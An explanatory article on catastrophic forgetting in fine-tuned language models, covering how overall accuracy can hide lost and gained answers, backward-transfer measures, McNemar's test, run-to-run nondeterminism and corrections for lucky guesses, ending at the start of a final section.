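# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models: falls in overall accuracy and changes in individual answers

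## What fine-tuning, benchmark accuracy and catastrophic forgetting are

Catastrophic forgetting is a marked fall in a neural network's performance on things it could already do, after it trains on something new. Psychologists described it in small networks at the end of the 1980s. It now concerns developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they nearly always fine-tune a model, which means training it further after its first, general training. Researchers usually look for forgetting by comparing the model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of the individual answers change.

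One example is S1.1-3B, a small model that its developers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The original model solved 65.0% of the problems and the fine-tuned one 64.8%, a difference of one problem. But the fine-tuned model failed on 51 problems that the original had solved, 10.2% of the set, and solved 50 that the original had got wrong.

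### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. (The "3B" in S1.1-3B stands for three billion.) Given some text, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge and varied body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. All of the model's abilities, from French grammar to long division, depend on the same set of weights.

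A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore do further work on it, called post-training, most of which is fine-tuning on a much smaller set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or another model write good responses to a list of prompts, and training makes those responses more probable, word by word, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics suits RL well because the program can score an answer by checking whether the final result matches the correct one.

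Fine-tuning changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on. The usual account of the risk, given in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), is that fine-tuning typically uses a narrower range of data than pretraining and can impair abilities the model acquired in pretraining. This risk matters more as developers rely more on this stage. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article about the international report of that name, efforts to improve AI increasingly focus on post-training.

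In this literature, "base model" can mean either a model that has only been pretrained or the model from which a particular fine-tuning started. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is a base model only in the second sense, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions before it was fine-tuned into S1.1-3B. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a researcher can test any two of them on the same questions.

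### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a set way of marking the answers. An evaluator runs the model on every question, a program marks each answer correct or incorrect, and the accuracy is the number correct divided by the number of questions. This single figure makes models easy to rank, and results tables usually include only the accuracy, not the marks for individual questions.

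The marks depend partly on how the evaluator generates text from the model. The network outputs probabilities for the next word, and the software around it normally picks one by a weighted random draw, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable word instead. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for the MATH-500 comparison, so random draws do not explain the 101 problems that either S1.1-3B or its predecessor solved and the other missed, though chance can still affect the results in other ways.

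### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran the experiment that gave catastrophic forgetting its name, using a network that only did addition. They first trained it on the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, 2+1 through 2+9 and 1+2 through 9+2, and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of training on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by fifteen rounds the network answered none of the ones correctly. Accuracy fell in the early rounds even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

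People also forget when they learn similar things in succession, but less severely than neural networks do. In a study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then gradually forgot these pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen later trained a network on a similar task. After an amount of new training that left people able to recall about half of the old pairs, the network could produce almost none of them.

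Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same thing in models of a different task, where a network studies items one after another and then has to recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also did not steadily improve with more learning at telling studied items from unstudied ones, and sometimes got worse. Ratcliff tested networks of several types and sizes, so the result is less likely to be due to one unusual design.

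Both papers suggested that forgetting happens because the network uses the same weights for old and new learning. After training on the ones, training on the twos moves the weights to a setting that works for the twos, and nothing in that second round penalises changes that ruin the network's answers on the ones. Researchers already knew that new learning would disturb old learning somewhat, but the size of the disturbance surprised them. French describes weight settings at which even a small change wipes out what the network had learned. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen, so designers cannot simply give every fact its own weights without losing that advantage.

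The order of the training material mattered a great deal. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the old and new material, the network learned both, because training adjusted the weights to fit both. Replay, still a common remedy for forgetting, applies the same idea by mixing examples of earlier tasks into the new training data.

These early studies scored forgetting item by item. The experimenter presented each old input and counted the item as forgotten if any of the network's outputs was not within 0.5 of the value it had learned to give. Accuracy was the percentage of items still correct. In the addition experiment, the fall in accuracy equalled the share of facts forgotten, because the network began the second stage with every ones fact correct and no answer on that list could improve. The two quantities can differ only when a model starts with some answers wrong, as every language model does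 on a benchmark of any difficulty.

A network that failed the item test could still retain some of the old material. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn it, and those that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly. Later work found other cases in which more had been lost, and by the time of French's review most discussions used both the item test and relearning time.

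### Backward transfer

Continual learning is the field that studies models that learn tasks one after another. One of its standard definitions comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). They noted that most earlier papers reported only the average performance over all tasks, which does not distinguish a model that learned a task badly from one that learned it well and then forgot it.

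They have the model learn T tasks in order, and after each one they test it on all T. Write R(j,i) for the accuracy on task i just after training on task j. Then R(i,i) is the accuracy on a task when the model has just finished learning it, and R(T,i) is the accuracy on the same task at the very end. Backward transfer is the average of the differences:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1

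The measure excludes the last task because no task follows it. Backward transfer is positive when later learning improves performance on earlier tasks and negative when it harms performance. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate catastrophic forgetting with "large negative" backward transfer but don't specify how large.

One of their tests used 20 tasks, each a set of handwritten digits rotated by its own angle. An ordinary network had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each task's examples, −0.25 after two passes and −0.40 after five. The last figure means that accuracy on the first 19 tasks ended an average of 40 percentage points lower than it was just after the network learned each one. Their own method stores some old examples and alters any update likely to raise the error on them. With five passes, its backward transfer was −0.02.

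This definition averages twice. Each R is the fraction of one task's test examples that the model answers correctly, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. The formula then averages over tasks, so gains and losses on different tasks can also cancel. If we treat MATH-500 as the earlier task and the fine-tuning of S1.1-3B as the later one, the backward transfer is 0.648 − 0.650 = −0.002, which by this definition is almost no forgetting.

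### Four outcomes for a question

A model asked the same question before and after fine-tuning can keep a correct answer, lose one, gain one, or be correct neither time. The following breakdown comes from the percentages that Li and colleagues report for S1.1-3B and its predecessor.

| | Correct after | Incorrect after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 274 kept | 51 lost | 325 |
| **Incorrect before** | 50 gained | 125 never correct | 175 |
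| **Total** | 324 | 176 | 500 |

The collective scores use only the totals, 325 and 324. A flip is a change between correct and incorrect from one version of a model to another, so lost and gained answers are both flips. (The word is also used when a chatbot changes its answer within a conversation.) Gained answers minus lost answers give the net change in the number of correct answers, here −1. Retention is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct afterwards, here 274 of 325, or 84.3%.

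The 51 lost answers are 10.2% of all the questions but 15.7% of those the original model got right. Li and colleagues report the first percentage as their "Lost Score". It cannot exceed the original model's accuracy, so a weak model can only have a low Lost Score, even if fine-tuning makes it lose every answer it had right.

"Never correct" applies only to the two versions being compared. A model may solve a problem halfway through fine-tuning and fail on it at the end. Li and colleagues looked for such cases by examining models' checkpoints. They call it temporal forgetting when some checkpoint during fine-tuning answers a question correctly but the final model does not. They use "catastrophic forgetting" for a marked drop in overall performance, whereas temporal forgetting concerns answers to individual questions and can occur even as overall performance improves.

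Some papers use these terms differently. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as the share of questions that go from correct to incorrect, and backward transfer as the share that go from incorrect to correct. They propose these measures as a replacement for Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's task-level measure, reasonably arguing that learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The two definitions give very different numbers. On MATH-500, S1.1-3B has a backward transfer of −0.2 percentage points under the older definition. Under the newer one, before any correction for guessing, it has a backward transfer of +10.0% and forgetting of 10.2%. Other papers call lost and gained answers 1→0 and 0→1 transitions, or negative and positive flips.

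Mixing up these terms can lead to faulty arguments. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.2% to 39.7%, a fall of 6.5 points, and that 9.1% of the questions went from correct to incorrect. The paper calls this second figure the forgetting rate and discusses it under catastrophic forgetting. The fall is smaller than the forgetting rate, and the paper takes this as support for the view that the model got worse mainly by losing knowledge. But the fall is the share of answers lost minus the share gained (here about 2.6% of the questions), so it can never be larger than the forgetting rate, whatever caused the losses.

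## How one accuracy figure can hide gains and losses

S1.1-3B solved just one problem fewer than its predecessor, even though 101 answers flipped between right and wrong, because the gains nearly cancelled the losses. When a paper reports only the accuracy before and after, a reader can use the same arithmetic to work out how many answers the model could have lost.

### Gained answers minus lost answers

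Let K be the share of questions that a model answers correctly both before and after fine-tuning, L the share it loses and G the share it gains. The correct answers before fine-tuning are those the model will keep plus those it will lose, so the accuracy before is a = K + L. The correct answers afterwards are those it kept plus those it gained, so the accuracy after is b = K + G. Subtracting the first from the second cancels K:

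b − a = G − L

The equation holds for any model and any benchmark, whatever caused the flips. It determines the difference between G and L, but not the size of either. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new model that is one percentage point more accurate than the old one. The new model could have corrected 1% of the answers and lost none, or corrected 6% and got wrong another 5% that the old model got right.

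### How many answers a model could have lost

The two accuracies do put limits on L. A model can only lose answers it had right, so L is at most a. Every lost answer is wrong after fine-tuning, so L is also at most 1 − b, the share of wrong answers at the end. For the lower limit, rearrange the equation above to L = (a − b) + G. Since G cannot be negative, L is at least a − b, and when accuracy has risen the lower limit is simply zero. Together:

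max(0, a − b) ≤ L ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 70% to 72%. It now gets 280 questions wrong, and anywhere from 0 to 280 of those may be ones it used to get right.

| | Lost | Gained | Kept | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible losses | 0 | 20 | 700 | 280 |
| Unrelated errors | 196 | 216 | 504 | 84 |
| Most possible losses | 280 | 300 | 420 | 0 |

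The middle row shows the average result if the two versions' errors were independent. The new version would then get wrong 28% of the questions the old version got right, the same as its overall error rate. Real models normally lose fewer correct answers than this, because a question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

For S1.1-3B, the limits are 1 and 176 lost answers, and the actual number was 51. The limits are more useful when the final accuracy is very high or the fall is large. A model that ends at 95% cannot have lost more than 5% of the questions, and one that falls from 70% to 40% must have lost at least 30%. But a small fall or a rise from a moderate accuracy is compatible with a wide range of losses.

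Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies the same limits to experiments on online platforms and social programmes such as job training. The problem is worse there because each person gets only one of the two versions, so nobody can count the people whom the new one harmed. If a website's click rate is 50% under both the old and the new design, the change may have affected no one, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus narrows the range of possible harm by calculating the limits separately for groups of similar people and adding them up.

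Readers can narrow the range of possible losses when a paper splits benchmark results by subject. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are on history and 500 are on law. After fine-tuning, the model's correct answers fall from 490 to 470 in history and rise from 210 to 250 in law, so overall accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. In history, the model must have lost at least 20 correct answers, and it cannot have lost more than 30 because only 30 of its answers are wrong after fine-tuning. In law, it may have lost anywhere from 0 to 210. The total lost is therefore between 20 and 240, compared with 0 to 280 from the overall figures alone.

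Evaluators can count gains and losses directly by putting every question to the model before and after fine-tuning. Limits inferred from the two overall accuracies matter only because so many papers publish those accuracies without the results for individual questions.

### What the lost answers are a percentage of

Papers that count lost answers divide them by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all the questions, as Harmon and colleagues do, and calls the result the negative flip rate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses retention, which covers only the questions that the first model got right, and calls it a "compatibility score". *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) calls the same measure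 "backward trust compatibility". Cai and colleagues divide by the new model's errors, which gives the proportion of those errors that the old model would have avoided.

If the model that went from 70% to 72% lost 80 answers and gained 100, these measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, of all questions | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Lost, of those first answered correctly | 80 / 700 | 11.4% |
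| Retention | 620 / 700 | 88.6% |
| Lost, of the new model's errors | 80 / 280 | 28.6% |
| Lost, relative to unrelated errors | 80 / 196 | 40.8% |

The last row shows a second measure from Yan and colleagues, meant for comparing models of different accuracy. It divides the number of lost answers by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. For S1.1-3B, the result is about 45%.

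All five numbers describe the same 80 questions, so a reader who compares 8% in one paper with 11.4% in another may see a difference where there is none. Readers can also miss a real difference when two papers report the same figure. A model that starts at 40% accuracy and loses 8% of all questions has lost a fifth of its correct answers, which is much worse than the same 8% loss from a starting accuracy of 70%. The share of all questions is the right figure to compare with a change in accuracy, because every term in b − a = G − L is a share of all questions. Retention is better for judging how much of an earlier ability survived.

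A paper's wording does not always make clear which denominator it uses. Harmon and colleagues describe their measure, after a correction for guessing, as the fraction of items the model "genuinely knew before" that became wrong. That description implies dividing by the items the model knew before, but their formula divides by all the questions.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that retention can also hide changes in a model's errors. If the old and new versions are each right on 990 of 1,000 questions but their ten errors are on entirely different questions, retention is 99.0%, even though every error the new version makes is new to its users. The researchers therefore recommend also reporting the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too, which is zero in this case.

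### McNemar's test

A gain of two percentage points on 1,000 questions may be luck, and how likely that is depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. A model that loses 100 correct answers and gains 120 has the same net gain of 20 as one that loses 5 and gains 25, but the first model's gain is more likely to be luck because many more of its answers changed.

The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for this situation in 1947. It starts by assuming that the two versions are equally good overall, so each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The test ignores questions on which the two versions agree, because they don't show which version is better. It then checks whether the split between losses and gains is too uneven for a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 100 to 120 occurs in about one in five sets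 of 220 tosses, while one at least as uneven as 5 to 25 occurs in about three in 10,000 sets of 30.

McNemar's statistic gives nearly the same result without the need to add up coin-toss probabilities:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

McNemar's statistic divides the squared difference between gains and losses by their total. It is 20² / 220 = 1.8 for the first model and 20² / 30 = 13.3 for the second. By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which here requires a statistic above 3.84. Only the second model's gain is significant.

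Papers use several versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses one that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly less likely to give a significant result (the statistics become 1.6 and 12.0). When few answers flip, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight answers out of 20 and breaks one. Accuracy rises by 35 points, but the test uses only the nine questions whose answers changed, and the probability of a split this uneven is about 4%, just under the threshold.

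The standard error, which measures how far the observed change is likely to be from the true one, leads to the same conclusion. Score each question +1 if the model gained it, −1 if it lost it and 0 otherwise. The average score is G − L, the change in accuracy. The average of the squared scores is G + L, because squaring turns −1 into +1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for n questions:

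standard error = √{[G + L − (G − L)²] / n}

| | 100 lost, 120 gained | 5 lost, 25 gained |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 1.8 | 13.3 |
| Standard error | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.9 to +4.9 | +0.9 to +3.1 |

A reader with only the two accuracies cannot make this calculation. The usual fallback is to treat the two test runs as if they had used different questions. This gives a standard error of 2.0 points for both models, which is too large to detect either gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question wherever possible, because this adds precision without further testing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the fallback overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2 for a typical comparison between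 a model and its compressed version, with accuracy near 50% and flips on about 10% of questions.

So the more answers flip in both directions, the harder it is to tell whether average accuracy rose or fell. If answers kept flipping at the same rates, the first model's two-point gain would be statistically significant only on a benchmark of at least about 2,100 questions. The result for S1.1-3B is also uncertain, because its change of −0.2 points has a standard error of 2.0. "Almost no forgetting" is the best estimate, but the data are also compatible with a true fall of about four points or a rise of nearly as much.

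McNemar's test checks only for a net change. A model that lost 280 answers and gained 280 would have a statistic of zero, but that is no evidence that the losses were harmless or due to chance. Estimating how many answers flip by chance alone requires a different comparison, such as running the same model twice.

Kübler and colleagues think the net change in accuracy is the right thing to test. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with two compressed versions, which use lower-precision numbers in parts of the calculation, on 25,282 questions. Answers flipped between right and wrong on 8.7% of the questions for the first version and 9.0% for the second. But the first version's accuracy rose by 0.04 percentage points, while the second's fell by 0.79, a highly significant drop. A rule that treats flips on 5% or more of the questions as a sign of damage would reject both versions, and Kübler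 and colleagues think it would probably be wrong about the first. Yet the flips and net change imply that the first version lost correct answers on about 4.3% of the questions. Whether this counts as damage depends on whether the correct answers it gained make up for the ones it lost.

### Whether a gained answer makes up for a lost one

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the model's skill, meaning how well it would do on the whole pool. On this view, one lost and one gained answer cancel out, so S1.1-3B is about as good at mathematics as its predecessor, whichever MATH-500 problems it now fails. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, takes the same position for most benchmarks, except where the specific questions are the goal, such as a driving test with a published list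 of questions or an important open problem.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, calls the two aims "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The news site Executive Gov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions.

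Some evidence suggests that equally skilled models can score differently on a test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares networks from repeated runs of the same training. Their scores on a given test set varied, but the estimated standard deviation of their error rates on the whole population of possible test items was only 0.033 percentage points. However, these runs differed only by chance, while fine-tuning adds new data and so has more ways to improve one skill at the expense of another.

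Harmon and colleagues reject pooling for questions of fact. If a model knows a rule of NumPy, a numerical programming library, that does not help a programmer who needs the cloud service syntax it has forgotten. Two algebra problems may test the same method, but two facts are often related only by appearing in the same benchmark.

A single accuracy figure can also hide problems for people who already use the model. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for those patients, and the doctor, unaware of this, makes worse decisions about them.

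In one experiment, workers hired online played a game in which a simulated AI assistant called Marvin judged whether each of a series of objects was defective, at first with 80% accuracy. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also decline the judgment and work out the right answer themselves, which earned nothing. Accepting every judgment would also earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some workers. When the update introduced no new errors, workers did better. When it introduced errors on objects they had learned to trust Marvin with, they did worse than workers who kept the 80% version.

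This is good evidence that a more accurate model can be worse for its users, but the game's design made the effect more likely. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule that workers could learn, and mistakes cost four times as much as correct answers earned. Workers' performance also levelled off again as they learned the new pattern. A language model's errors on a benchmark seldom follow such a simple rule, so its users may never have had an accurate idea of which answers to trust.

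Software that relies on a model cannot adapt in this way unless someone rewrites it. Srivastava and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that scans receipts with a text-recognition model and checks the names on them against a list of fake names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros for the letter o. If a more accurate version of the model starts reading those zeros as letters, the name no longer matches the list and the fraud goes through.

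Even for someone who cares only about skill, average accuracy is enough only if the benchmark measures one skill, and many benchmarks cover several. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that two models with the same accuracy can solve different kinds of problems. Psychologists have disagreed since 1904 about whether human intelligence tests measure one ability or several, according to *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), which analyzes a benchmark of 14,042 questions on many subjects. If fine-tuning on mathematics adds 50 correct answers in algebra and removes 50 in history, the average stays the same even though two skills have changed. Separate scores for each subject would show both changes, but each score would still be an average over different facts.

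Counting lost answers is also difficult, because a model's result on a single question is an unreliable guide to what it can do. For *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), researchers pretrained ten models from different random starting points and fine-tuned each five times before drawing conclusions about individual questions. Most fine-tuning studies compare only one model before fine-tuning with one after. Harmon and colleagues also acknowledge that a lost answer may mean only that the model no longer produces something it still knows.

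The lost share is also an average. It gives an obscure date the same weight as a drug dosage, and an 8% loss could consist entirely of either. If the evaluator allows for chance, the lost share is a reasonable estimate of how much factual knowledge of a certain kind a model has stopped producing. But the doctor in the example would need to know which answers had changed, which is possible only if the evaluator publishes the marks for each question.

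## How many answers change by chance alone

Answers to 101 of the 500 MATH-500 problems flipped between S1.1-3B and its predecessor. Fine-tuning may not have caused all of these flips, because a model tested twice on the same questions seldom gets exactly the same ones right.

### Random draws

Suppose a model samples its answers and solves a certain problem with probability p. Over two runs, the chance that it solves the problem the first time and misses it the second is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so losses and gains roughly cancel and accuracy hardly changes. The chance of a loss is zero for problems the model always or never solves, and greatest at p = 0.5, where it is one in four. If 20% of a benchmark's questions have p = 0.5 and the rest never vary, the model will lose about 5% of all questions and gain about 5% between two runs, even with no training in between.

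Wang calls the average of p(1 − p) over a benchmark the prediction variance, and proposes a formula for how p varies from question to question. The formula implies that a model with accuracy a loses about a(1 − a)/2 of the questions between two runs. S1.1-3B's predecessor had an accuracy of 65%, which gives a loss of about 11%, slightly more than the 10.2% that S1.1-3B lost. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the S1.1-3B test used greedy decoding and the formula describes randomly sampled answers.

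The formula can also greatly overestimate the loss. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, drew repeated answers from Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Two answers to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, which means a loss of about 3.3%. The typical model in their study scored about 50% on TruthfulQA, and the formula gives a loss of 12.5% for that accuracy.

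A model's overall accuracy can stay nearly constant across repeated runs while many of its individual answers change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gave models the same four-option general-knowledge test ten times. Llama-3-8B averaged 59.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, but it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten on just 53% of the questions. Some of the variation was between one wrong option and another, which would not count as a flip. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions was consistent on 79% of the questions, so fine-tuning can change the amount of chance variation.

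These figures are for a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the draws are, and zero corresponds to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 11% of the questions. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0.

Newer models also vary widely in how many answers flip between runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) includes two runs of each model on about 294 queries. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 (10.9%).

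### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the type and number of chips and with how many requests they process together. When two words are almost equally probable, these small differences can change which one is chosen.

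*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of a model on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" came out ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two texts differ from that word on, and because each later word depends on the ones before it, the final answers can differ too.

Yuan and colleagues tested models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of simultaneous requests. With a common 16-bit number format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave responses that were not identical across the setups for more than 90% of the MATH-500 problems. With a more precise 32-bit format, it did so for only 2.2%. In the 16-bit format, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the setups was 1.0 percentage points on MATH-500 and 9.2 points on AIME 2024,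 a set of 30 competition problems. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) found accuracy differences of up to 15% across ten runs of models configured to be deterministic.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, with greedy decoding and no training between runs. Nine answers changed from right to wrong, and six changed from wrong to right. Someone who believed the second run came from a fine-tuned version would have attributed all 15 changes to training.

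Across three repeats of this comparison, between 4.5% and 8.0% of the answers flipped. Xu and colleagues then tested whether simultaneous requests caused the flips. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 answers flipped, but only four flipped when they sent the problems one at a time.

The share of answers that flip also depends on the questions. Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found flips on 1.2% to 2.3% of the questions, including reworded versions. Most models in their study solved over 90% of GSM8K, so few questions were borderline. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 problems, many of which Qwen3-8B solves only some of the time. On these, 18.9% of the greedy answers flipped without any training.

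On MATH-500, greedy reruns of Qwen3-8B changed at most 8.0% of answers, while 20.2% (101 answers) flipped between S1.1-3B and its predecessor. Chance probably doesn't explain most of those flips, though a 3B model may vary more than an 8B one. Rerunning the predecessor would give a better estimate of how many are due to chance.

### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

On a multiple-choice test, a model can also be right without knowing the answer. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks at random among its k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Since one guess succeeds for every k − 1 that fail, a model with accuracy a gets this share of the questions right by luck:

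lucky share = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

For example, a model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets 20% of them wrong and 6.7% right by luck. It therefore guesses on 26.7% of the questions and answers the other 73.3% correctly without guessing.

Harmon and colleagues use the lucky share to estimate how many answers a model would lose and gain by guessing. If accuracy is a before fine-tuning and b after it:

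lost by chance = [(1 − a)/(k − 1)] × (1 − b)

gained by chance = (1 − a) × [(1 − b)/(k − 1)]

A loss by chance requires a lucky guess before fine-tuning and a wrong answer afterwards, and a gain requires the reverse. They subtract these amounts from the observed shares of lost and gained answers, L and G, and replace any negative result with zero:

adjusted loss = max(L − lost by chance, 0)

adjusted gain = max(G − gained by chance, 0)

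The two chance terms are always equal, so the correction doesn't alter the net change unless one of the results would have been negative. An evaluator who already has the marks for each question can apply the correction without running the model again.

The correction assumes that a model without the answer is equally likely to pick any option, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent. The first assumption fails if the model can rule some options out. A model that always narrows four options down to two will guess right half the time, so at 80% accuracy, lucky guesses make up 20% of all its answers, not 6.7%.

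### Testing the correction

Harmon and colleagues make an arithmetic error in their worked example. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model loses 10% of the answers. They report an adjusted loss of "about 6%", but their formula gives a chance loss of 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 2%, so the adjusted loss should be 8%.

A larger problem is that the formula can count chance changes as forgetting even when a model forgets nothing. This calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their assumptions. Suppose the model that scores 80% with four options knows the same answers after fine-tuning but makes all its guesses afresh. It was guessing on 26.7% of the questions. On each of these, the chance of a right guess followed by a wrong one is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all its answers change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 0.20/3 × 0.20 = 1.3%, and the remaining 3.7% looks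 like forgetting.

The formula subtracts too little because it applies the average error rate after fine-tuning, 20%, to questions the model guessed right before. The model still has to guess on those questions, so its chance of getting each one wrong is 75%. The average rate would be right only if whether the model has to guess on a question after fine-tuning were independent of whether it had to guess before.

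The same calculation for other accuracies, again with four options and no change in knowledge, gives:

| Accuracy | Lost through new guesses | Subtracted by the formula | Left over as apparent forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The correction is exact for a model that knows nothing, but it removes a smaller share of the chance losses as accuracy rises. The remaining chance losses never exceed 4.7% of questions when there are four options, or 6.3% when there are two. Harmon and colleagues classify forgetting below 10% as low, so this error alone could not make a model that had forgotten nothing appear to show moderate forgetting.

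Real models do not make new guesses so freely. If they did, a model that took the same test ten times would be consistent only on the questions it knew. The results from Pinhanez and colleagues at a temperature of 0.3 make it possible to check this:

| Model | Accuracy | Share known, if the rest are random guesses | Same option at least 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% | 45% | 53% |
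| Llama-3-8B, instruction-following version | 64.5% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 74% | 98% |

Llama-3-8B fits the know-or-guess model fairly well, but Llama-3.3-70B does not. The larger model chose the same wrong option at least nine times out of ten on 18% of the questions, which accounts for nearly all of its errors. For a model like this, the 5% in the calculation greatly overestimates how many answers change between two runs.

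Fine-tuning might change a model's guesses even if the model gives the same answer on every run. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question and always picks B, which happens to be right. After fine-tuning, it always picks C. It has lost a correct answer but no knowledge, and rerunning either version wouldn't reveal that the original answer was a guess.

Harmon and colleagues also compared their adjusted measure with one that doesn't use the formula. They ran each test with at least three seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. For each pair of seeds, they kept only the questions on which the two runs had the same result before training and the same result after it. They calculated the share of these questions that went from correct to incorrect. Across tests and subjects, this share was highly correlated with the adjusted loss.

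Requiring two runs to agree is a stricter filter than the formula. In the 80% example with free guessing, it would reduce the false loss from 5% to about 1%. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that lucky guesses don't explain why forgetting looks worse in some subjects than in others. It is weaker evidence about the amount of forgetting, because a measure that was always three points too high would still correlate perfectly with the correct one. The filter also cannot remove consistent guesses, such as the switch from B to C.

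### Being right at least once

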